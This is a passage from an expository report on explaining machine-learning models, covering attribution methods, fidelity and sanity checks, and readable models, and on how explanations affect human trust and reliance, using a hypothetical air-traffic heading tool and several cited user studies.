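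Shapley values divide one output among the features according to a particular idea of fairness. They cannot show how features work together or what the output would be if one of them changed. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a more general result that, without further assumptions about the model, even a large positive attribution does not establish that a feature is important to the prediction.

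The calculation is also long, because a model with 25 features, like the one for patients on ventilators, has more than 33 million combinations of known and unknown features. SHAP, a set of methods that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, therefore estimates the values. It must also define what "not known" means, usually by filling in the missing feature with values from other cases and averaging the outputs. This can create combinations that never occur, such as an airliner's height with a light aircraft's speed.

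A partial dependence plot describes the model in general. To plot closing speed, the software takes $n$ recorded cases, sets the closing speed to, say, 300 knots in all of them, leaves the other features $r_i$ alone and averages the outputs. It repeats this for other speeds $s$ to get a curve:

$$\mathrm{PD}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s, r_i)$$

The curve shows how the average output changes as one feature changes. It doesn't explain any single case, and opposite effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model rates the risk of turning an aircraft by various angles, and a second aircraft is on the left in half the recorded cases and on the right in the rest. Turning right lowers the risk when the second aircraft is on the left and raises it when it is on the right. The curve for turn angle could then be flat even though every individual output depends on that angle.

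A counterfactual, the small change that would reverse an output, comes from a search. The software looks for an altered case $x'$ that gets close to a desired output $y'$ and stays near the original $x$, by minimising

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\lambda$ sets how much reaching the desired output matters. A controller might learn that the tool would have proposed no turn if the second aircraft had been 400 feet higher. This answers what would have had to be different, but it does not reveal how the model reached its output, and there is seldom only one counterfactual. A closing speed 60 knots lower might do just as well. Whether 400 feet is a smaller change than 60 knots depends on the distance measure, which the developer chose.

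### Testing an explanation against the model

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes what the model computes from what a human would do given the same input, and notes that tests of fidelity are not equivalent. One test checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Exact Shapley values always pass, including those shown as identical bars for two different risk models, so passing this test is little evidence of fidelity by itself.

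Other tests alter the input. In a deletion test, the software removes parts of an image in order, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest, and records the model's confidence at each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall early. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. Researchers plot the confidence and report the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes both tests on 200 images of hand signs. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order, and insertion gave 0.888, compared with 0.605. Both results show that the regions Grad-CAM highlighted mattered to this model.

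An image with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data, however, so the model's confidence may fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a model that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and clear. They compared seven explanation methods and four ways of removing part of a scan. When they replaced patches with black, Grad-CAM and random order had almost the same deletion scores, 0.347 and 0.355. When they instead prevented the model from using the selected patches, without painting over them, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order 0.512. A team that tried only black patches might have concluded that Grad-CAM was no better than random order for this model.

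### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map depends on what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the trained numbers in several networks with random ones, working backwards from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. The largest network, Inception v3, classifies photographs, and the others classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

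Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, as did a hybrid that multiplies it by Grad-CAM. On Inception v3, their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, but if the signs were ignored, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

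The bird's outline still appears because it comes from the picture itself. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Even a single convolutional layer with random weights gives different gradients at an edge than in a uniform area. When a method multiplies gradients by pixel values, as integrated gradients does, the picture can remain visible in the map whatever the gradients are. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted next to the label "bird" will readily accept it as the reason for the label.

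These tests are only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, used specially made images of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, producing maps that picked out the relevant object and differed visibly from a random network's. In an ordinary photograph, the relevant object is often also the most prominent, so a trained network and a random one may well produce similar maps.

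### Have newer methods done better?

In the breast MRI study, the newer methods mostly did not outperform Grad-CAM. HiResCAM, a revision of Grad-CAM intended to be more faithful, had a deletion score of 0.417 when patches were removed from the model's computation, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. GMAR, which was designed for transformers, the type of network used in the study, scored about 0.445. Gradient attention rollout, another transformer method, equalled Grad-CAM overall and did slightly better when only the first 30 per cent of deletions were counted. The model classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, and nobody knows whether the ranking would hold for a better model.

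In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of the training data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so the networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, which made it uninformative, and in the third it was absent. The networks trained on the first version did use the shortcut. Their score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs.

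The researchers then ran five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a form of SHAP but not Grad-CAM, on the same test images with and without the watermark. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whichever data the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in importance, while whether it had been a useful or useless clue in training explained 2 or 3 per cent. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network was using it as a shortcut.

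Some of that importance may be genuine. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had one, so the watermarks must have affected their outputs. But Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had the high numbers. The networks were about as accurate as before, yet the form of SHAP that Clark and colleagues used now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, instead of more.

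SHAP also did poorly in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which compares its attributions with the effects of directly adjusting 116 features inside a network. The attributions and the measured effects correlated at only 0.25 to 0.28 on how much each feature mattered, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They did not reliably agree on whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

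*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) accepts gradient maps for quick inspection, but argues that finding out what a model relies on requires changing the image or searching for the set of regions that determines the output. This seems right, though it requires running the model many more times. Deletion and insertion tests also provide less independent evidence of fidelity for a method that searches for the regions with the largest effect on confidence, because such a method will naturally do well on them.

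### Why an expert's markings are a different yardstick

Some researchers check heat maps against doctors' opinions instead. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of 10 kinds of abnormality. Other radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. The researchers measured how much the marked areas overlapped and how often a map's hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as one might expect from its coarse grid.

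The study is good evidence that these maps are a poor guide to where a disease is, but it doesn't show whether they match what the model computes. Suppose a model recognises collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly against an outline of the collapsed lung. A map that highlighted the middle of every chest might cover the lung and score well, while hiding the model's reliance on the tube. So a poor match can come from the map or from the model, and a good match can come from luck. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) therefore measures agreement with prior knowledge separately and calls it "coherence".

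Medical papers often report only how well explanations agree with clinical judgement. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed Grad-CAM maps for 100 chest X-rays and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. The model had classified all 100 correctly, so the review did not cover errors, where an odd map would have been most informative. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion in 91 per cent of cases. Both results are encouraging, but neither tests whether the prediction would change if the highlighted region were removed. In an example malignant scan from Poolpol and colleagues, every method that explains one specific answer highlighted the lesion. Yet over the whole test set, those methods' deletion scores, which measure how the model's output changes as highlighted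 pixels are removed, ranged from 0.336 to 0.447.

### Models that are readable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, considers all this effort misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equal to the model and make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it misleads in the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin would rather build models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

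She also denies that this generally reduces accuracy. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data come in columns that already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. In one of her examples, a handful of rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that some American courts use. A data set usually permits many different models of about equal accuracy, and she thinks at least one of them is likely to be readable. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well.

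The main example of a readable model for such data is the generalised additive model. It gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(\hat{y}) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted value, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and $g$ is a fixed conversion, for instance one that keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. To see why the model gave an output, a person reads one value off each curve and adds them up. The curves resemble partial dependence plots, but they are the complete model, so their fidelity doesn't need testing if the software draws them correctly.

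If we ignore the conversion, curves for single features could reproduce the additive risk model exactly, but not the first model, in which the combination of closing speed and height gap adds 0.30. Developers can add terms for selected pairs of features, each shown as a coloured grid. The first model's output is then 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.70. The Shapley bars did not show the last term separately. This works for a few pairs, but 25 measurements form 300 pairs, too many grids for anyone to keep in mind. When two features rise and fall together, training may also divide their joint effect between the two curves almost arbitrarily. The curves then still describe the model accurately but can mislead a doctor about the disease.

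Images are harder to explain because the same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next, so a curve for each pixel would be meaningless. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote in 2016 that deep networks sacrifice readable components for better performance. Class activation mapping, the predecessor of their method, Grad-CAM, required developers to rebuild the network so that its heat map followed directly from its structure. In their comparison, the rebuilt network misclassified 33.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 30.4 per cent for the original, which Grad-CAM could explain without any change to the network.

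Rudin answers that designers can make image models readable too, for instance by having them compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a network designed to produce a map of the image patches it uses. The map changed considerably when the researchers randomised the network, so HiT passes Adebayo's test. But even an exact map doesn't show what evidence the network used within those patches.

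Critics also reply that if a complicated model finds more tumours, insisting on a readable one will lead to deaths. Rudin's rule still stands, because it applies only where performance is equal, but developers have to build both kinds of model and compare them for each task. A readable model is worth trying for the heading tool, because the tool's features have names. Separate curves for the raw positions and speeds of two aircraft would be of little use, since a conflict depends on all of them together. Developers could first compute how close the two aircraft will come and give that distance its own curve, which a controller could probably follow. They would still have to test it with controllers, because the Assess MS team also chose rules that a person could in theory follow, and the neurologists could not use them.

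## What is trust in a model, and why would an explanation build it?

Many developers expect controllers to trust the heading tool if it comes with an explanation that matches the model and that controllers can follow. That trust is desirable only if the tool is good, and it affects safety only if it changes what controllers do with the tool's proposals. In everyday speech, people use "trust" to mean both the feeling and the behaviour, and often the quality of the thing trusted, so researchers have had to separate these meanings.

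### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* by Lee and See (2004) gives a definition that many researchers use. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. A controller who trusts the heading tool but ignores its latest proposal is not relying on it in that case.

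Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Operators may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may decide that using it would take more effort than it saves. An overloaded controller may also accept a heading from a tool he doubts because he has no time to work out another one. Reliance also depends on operators' confidence in their own ability.

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See class this as misuse. The opposite failure is disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

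Trustworthiness is a property of the system and does not depend on how people feel about it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) ties it to a "contract", meaning a particular thing people expect the system to do. The heading tool might deserve trust to keep two aircraft apart in clear weather, but not to do so around thunderstorms or to produce its proposals in time for a radio call. Asking whether controllers trust the tool is therefore incomplete without asking what they trust it to do.

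Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of performance. If a tool improves from being right half the time to nearly always, but a controller's trust rises only from 6 to 7 out of 10, the resolution is poor. Specificity is how far trust distinguishes between the system's functions. A controller with highly specific trust might readily accept the tool's height changes but check every turn.

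### What tool builders claim

People who build visual tools for machine learning often give trust as their reason. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, surveyed 200 papers on such tools from a 12-year period. They adopt Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, but state that they use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably.

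That choice combines two claims. The first is that a display helps people find faults and so leads to a better model. The survey divides this work into five levels: the raw data, the processed data, the learning method, the finished model, and the evaluation together with users' expectations. A researcher who answered the team's questionnaire gave an example from the first level, in which patients with Parkinson's disease wore sensors on their wrists. The researchers could not easily see how the data had been collected, and their model classified cutting the grass as tremor. A display that exposed this mistake would have made the model more trustworthy, even if everyone who saw the display trusted the model less.

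The other claim is that a display makes people more willing to accept a model. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues write that enabling people to trust a decision is "probably the easiest way to reduce the objection" to it. Assessors should be wary of this argument, because reducing objections is useful only when the objections are mistaken.

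The questionnaire shows how popular visual tools are among people who build models. Its 27 respondents, nearly all with a computing education, rated 15 statements from 1 to 5. Most answers to the 14 statements that proposed a use of visualisation were 4 or 5. The respondents clearly rejected the remaining statement, that one well-designed performance figure would be enough to judge a model. These ratings show what developers want to see, but they don't establish whether the displays work, and they reveal little about controllers or clinicians. One respondent also warned that people who steer a model's training through a display may "fish" for the results they want.

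Builders of explanation tools have seldom tested the claim that explanations build trust. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, reviewed 35 papers that presented such tools between 2015 and 2019. Many named trustworthiness as a design goal, but few checked whether users found the tool trustworthy, and only one discussed the fidelity of its explanations. The review also covered 21 studies that compared different systems or displays. Fifteen of these measured trust in the model, but of the 17 that included explanations, only 3 measured trust in the explanation itself.

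In *Trust at every step*, Antweiler and Fuchs (2025) list confusing trust with trustworthiness among the common mistakes in developing clinical tools. They report that transparency can produce undue trust and make users worse at detecting errors, yet they also list failing to use interactive visual tools as a mistake. They propose "trust quality gates", checkpoints at which clinicians and data scientists test a project against criteria they agreed before development. The gates would need an upper limit on trust as well as a lower one, because a team that only checks whether clinicians trust the model enough will pass a poor model with a convincing display.

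### From seeing reasons to relying wisely

The case for explanations usually depends on a chain of steps. A controller sees why the heading tool proposes a right turn and compares those reasons with what she knows about traffic. From this she forms a correct picture of where the model does well and badly. She then follows it where it does well and overrides it where it does badly.

Jacovi and colleagues describe an example in which this could work very well. In a version adapted to air traffic, a program predicts whether two aircraft will come into conflict and is right only half the time. It is right in 90 per cent of cases when both aircraft are flying level and in 10 per cent when one is climbing, and the two situations are equally common. An explanation reveals that the program ignores climb rates. The controller can now use it for level aircraft and ignore it for the others, so the program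 has become useful even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

The example works because the errors follow a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if errors are random and nobody can detect them, you get the most answers right by always following a tool that is better than you on average and never following one that is worse. An explanation cannot improve on that rule, because it cannot help the user tell which answers are wrong.

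Even when there is a pattern, the reasons an explanation gives may not be the actual basis for the model's output. Guided backpropagation, for example, could produce a convincing image of a bird for a network with random weights. Users may not notice the difference. Sperrle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a system about as much with a placebo explanation, which had no real content, as with a genuine one.

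Comparing a model's output with one's own knowledge is a limited safeguard, because it tests whether the model agrees with the user, who may be wrong. Ooge and Verbert (2021), in *Trust in Prediction Models*, showed a chart forecasting food prices five years ahead to four people from food and agriculture, all experienced in predictive modelling. The forecast was a simple curve that the researchers had fitted to past prices purely for illustration. One participant trusted it from the beginning because prices usually go up. Trust tended to rise when the chart matched participants' expectations and fall when it did not. Two participants ended up trusting the model and two did not, despite their similar expertise. The study shows that an expert can find a crude model's output reasonable, though four participants are too few to show how common this is.

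Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, found a related tendency when they interviewed 15 students and engineers who knew machine learning. Several thought it less serious for a program to mistake a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane. That makes sense for sorting holiday photographs, but in air traffic control the more plausible mistake may be more dangerous. A controller will immediately reject a proposal to turn an airliner 170 degrees, but a 15-degree turn looks like ordinary good practice even when 20 degrees are needed. If an explanation makes such a proposal look even more reasonable, the controller would be safer without the explanation.

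People may also scrutinise a system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). A model trained on controllers' past instructions could well share some of their mistakes. It would then agree with the controller in just those cases, for the same bad reasons, when scrutiny is most needed. The opposite problem arises when a model is right for reasons an expert would not use, as may have happened with some of the boxes in the multiple sclerosis project, and the expert rejects its sound advice.

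Explanations of single cases are unlikely to give a controller a correct picture of the model's limits. After 50 good explanations of ordinary conflicts, she still has no evidence about how the model handles thunderstorms, unless she notices that weather never appears among the reasons. Sperrle and colleagues warn that an explanation can describe one output correctly while hiding that the model as a whole is inadequate. Even a controller who understands the limits has to apply that knowledge to two converging aircraft, perhaps in less than a minute and with a dozen others on the screen.

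### When the display earns the trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is trusting a model because it has a polished interface. The interface does not make the predictions any better, but well-funded projects can afford both good models and good interfaces, so the two often go together and the user may be right for a while.

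If the heading tool's wind data became unreliable after an update, the screen would still show the same neat arrows and ranked list of reasons, and these would still correctly describe what the model computes from the bad data. A controller who trusted the tool because of its track record would have some chance of noticing that its performance had changed, but one who trusted it because of the arrows would not, and might trust it even more if the update also improved the graphics. Before the update, both controllers might have given the same trust score on a questionnaire, and that score might have suited the tool's actual quality.

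Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that would tell these controllers apart. Researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how far the trust is warranted. For the heading tool, one group of controllers could use the normal version in a simulator while another uses a deliberately damaged version with the same display. If both groups report the same trust, it probably comes from the display rather than the model's performance. Sessions must be long enough for controllers to meet the damaged version's errors, because otherwise they can't tell that it is damaged.

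### Questionnaires, agreement and two ratios

Most studies that measure trust use questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The answers are hard to compare because people mean different things by "trust". Heuer and Breiter asked their interviewees to distinguish trusting a system from relying on its predictions. Many regarded the two as the same or nearly the same, while one said he would rely on a system without trusting it. Jacovi and colleagues object that without risk there is no trust to measure. A volunteer who is already sure of the answer to a trivial task does not depend on the program, so researchers learn very little by asking whether he trusts it.

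People's reports of their trust and reliance also match their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reported reliance accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the advice. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, average trust was nearly the same with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45), yet people with explanations accepted more of the corrections they needed.

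Agreement rates measure behaviour by recording how often a user's final decision matches the advice. However, a high rate may mean that the user accepts bad advice as readily as good, and it also includes cases where the user would have given the same answer without the tool. Calculating the rate separately for right and wrong advice fixes the first problem but not the second.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide alone, see the advice, and decide again. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right, and they calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of the user's initial errors that the user corrects by following correct advice:

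$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases initially wrong, advice right, finally right}}{\text{cases initially wrong, advice right}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of correct initial judgements that the user keeps when the advice is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases initially right, advice wrong, finally right}}{\text{cases initially right, advice wrong}}$$

Perfectly appropriate reliance would make both ratios equal to 1. Someone who follows all the advice scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, and ignoring all of it reverses the scores. A drawback of the method is that asking for a first decision may change the second. A controller who has committed to an answer may defend it, or may have thought harder than usual to reach it.

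### One hundred cases

Suppose controllers in a simulator decide, yes or no, whether each of 100 pairs of aircraft needs an instruction. A tool then gives its own answer, which is right for 80 pairs and wrong for 20. The controllers' initial answers were wrong for 25 of the 80 pairs the tool gets right, and right for 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. One group sees only the tool's answer, while another group with the same initial answers also sees an explanation. Nobody changes an answer that matches the tool's.

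| Advice | Initial answer | Cases | Finally right without explanation | Finally right with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 77 | 79 |

The controllers alone would have got 65 cases right. The advice raises this to 77 and the explanation to 79, which a developer could fairly report as an improvement. Agreement with the tool rises from 83 cases to 91, which might also look like success.

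With the explanation, relative AI reliance rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but relative self-reliance falls from 70 to 40 per cent. Controllers accept more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and they gain overall because the tool is usually right. Missed corrections fall from 10 to 5, while cases where the advice leads a controller to give up a right answer double from 3 to 6.

If an error caused by the advice does three times as much harm as a missed correction, the total harm is 3 × 3 + 10 = 19 without the explanation and 6 × 3 + 5 = 23 with it. These totals omit the 10 cases in which everybody was wrong, which would add the same amount to both. The explanation makes matters worse whenever an error caused by the advice does more than one and two-thirds times as much harm as a missed correction.

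It is debatable whether an error caused by the tool's advice should count for more than one the tool fails to prevent. The passengers in a near miss are in the same danger either way, and someone who counts only outcomes would prefer 21 errors to 23. Schemmer and colleagues think it makes a major ethical difference whether the advice led a person to abandon the right answer or the person could not have found it anyway. An assessor may also hold a new tool to a stricter standard for the harm it introduces than for the harm it fails to prevent. In practice, the weights for the two kinds of error need to be settled before the trial, because afterwards each side can choose the ones that suit it.

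Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter threshold, calling reliance appropriate only if the person and the tool together do better than either alone. Neither 77 nor 79 passes, because the tool alone gets 80. Even with this threshold, accuracy is a poor target here, because a controller could match the tool's 80 by accepting all its advice, which would produce 10 errors caused by the advice and a cost of 30, the worst result of all.

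The trade-off also occurs with real people. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples accepted more corrections than with feature-based explanations, but kept fewer correct judgements than with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) likewise reports no measurable difference between the effect of explanations on people's readiness to follow right advice and the effect on their readiness to follow wrong advice.

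### How controllers come to trust their tools

All these measures concern one person looking at one display, but trust can have other sources. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's reasoning from trust in its record. For example, a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, or one who has made correct diagnoses for years. Trusting a model's record means trusting its evaluation, which may be a set of test cases, performance in service, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model.

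Air traffic controllers seem to depend heavily on the second kind. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two British operations rooms and simulator training, and talked at length with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, but it concerns the tools that controllers already use, including one that warns of possible conflicts.

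One controller recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed were never conflicts, so he had to get "good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another considered 90 per cent of a tool's output accurate and took extra care in situations where it had misled him before. Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge of when to trust a tool as "trust contours", which mark areas of higher and lower trust and which controllers keep revising.

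British controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, and members of a watch exchange tips about what a tool is useful for and where it goes wrong. Trainees also learn from instructors. Procedures let each controller rely on the next without inspecting that person's reasoning. Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the two controllers agree on its heading and height, and colleagues regard handing it over in any other way as bad controlling. Lee and See's model accounts for these influences, since it includes organisational structure, reputation and gossip, but experiments on explanations usually leave them out.

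Sharing experience matters most for rare faults. Suppose the heading tool makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 proposals and a controller sees 20 proposals per shift. She will see the mistake about once in 500 shifts, or more than two years of work. If the 20 controllers on a watch tell one another about the mistakes they see, each will hear of this one about every 25 shifts.

Procter and Rouncefield did not compare the controllers' beliefs with records of how the tools performed, so the ethnography does not show that controllers trust the tools in the right situations. Someone used to dismissing half of all alerts may eventually dismiss a real one. Controllers also told them that different watches use the same tools differently, which may be harmless or may mean that some watches have misjudged the tools. A tip about a tool is valid only until the tool changes. If the developers retrain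 the heading tool every six months, controllers may be relying on outdated knowledge, and when the tool is first installed they have no experience of how it behaves.

Procter and Rouncefield still consider explanations critically important for future automated controllers, but for a different purpose from the one in the experiments. They want human controllers to connect a tool's behaviour with the circumstances in which it occurs, and so learn its strengths and weaknesses. Much of that learning could happen in a training simulator, where an instructor can pause the traffic and rerun the situation behind a bad proposal with one aircraft climbing more slowly, and the controller has more than a minute to look at the reasons.

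## Do visual explanations improve people's reliance and decisions?

In most experiments, people given the same advice have decided about equally well with and without an explanation. Both groups need the same advice because a good tool usually improves decisions by itself. If controllers who use the heading tool with explanations do better than controllers who have no tool, the advice alone could account for the difference.

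*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* shows how easily the effect of a model's advice can be mistaken for the effect of explaining it. The study's 121 participants had to identify patients with strep throat, a bacterial infection. On average, they detected 10 per cent of the infected patients with a standard clinical rule and about 60 per cent with a model's advice. One group saw how much each feature contributed to the model's output, another saw example cases, and a third saw only general figures on the model's performance. All three groups averaged between 60 and 62 per cent, so the explanations did not measurably add to the improvement.

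### Faces, apartments and beer reviews

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, recruited 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Some guessed alone, some also saw a model's estimate, and others saw the estimate with one of three kinds of saliency map. The genuine map came from the model that made the estimate and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. The second came from a model trained on pictures whose background brightness varied with the person's age, so it often highlighted the background. The third was a random pattern near the edge of the picture. All the estimates came from the same model, so any difference between the three map groups had to come from the maps.

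People guessing alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average. Seeing the estimate reduced this to 8.4 years. Adding a map did not change the error significantly. It averaged 8.0 years with the genuine map, 8.5 with the map from the wrong model and 8.7 with the random map. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about one year, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

Chu and colleagues also measured what they call trust by how close a person's guess was to the model's estimate. This is really a measure of agreement, and bad maps did not significantly reduce it. People rated the genuine maps 5.37 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, and the random ones 4.71. One participant thought the model did "a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with its estimates because the ages sounded mostly correct.

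That participant had a point, because the estimates were equally good in every group and ignoring a bad map did no harm. The experiment shows that people do not readily treat an odd map as a warning, but it can't show how much this harms their decisions when the estimates are bad too.

Saliency maps may be too vague to help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete explanation instead. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple additive formula. Some saw only the predicted price, while others also saw every number in the formula, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, so their explanation was exactly faithful to the model. The formula used either two features or eight, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always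 gave the same prediction.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula understood it well enough to guess its predictions better than any other group. They reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But on ordinary apartments they followed the predictions no more closely than that group did, even though they would have done better by copying them.

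The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, produced the same result, although the difference in reported confidence disappeared.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. But the researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had made them up. A real tool would need software to recognise unusual cases, and that software would miss some.

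Readable formulas did help the researchers themselves. They could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which gave them the idea for the trick apartment. Finding a model's weak points is a different task from using its advice on one case, and the experiment gives no reason to avoid readable models when looking for weak points.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies that had favoured explanations, the model was usually much better than the people. For example, in a study of predicting low blood oxygen, people scored 0.66 alone, the model scored 0.81, and people helped by the model and its explanations scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect. When a model is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more often will look helpful, even though using the model alone would give the best result.

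Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the model and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who received advice also saw how confident the model was. Some of them also saw highlighted words or phrases or, for the logic questions, short written reasons.

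For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's advice and its confidence figure were right 89 per cent of the time. With the words that counted most for the model's answer highlighted, the figure was 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant gain in any of the three tasks, even when a human expert had prepared them.

On beer reviews and logic questions, these averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, people did slightly better with explanations even when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on the book reviews without help, which may have taught them to be careful with the model.

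Bansal and colleagues also tried a display that highlighted the evidence against the model's answer whenever its confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the model less in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Even so, 70 per cent of people judging beer reviews found the assistance useful when an expert had chosen the highlights, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence figure.

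### Clinicians with good and bad advice

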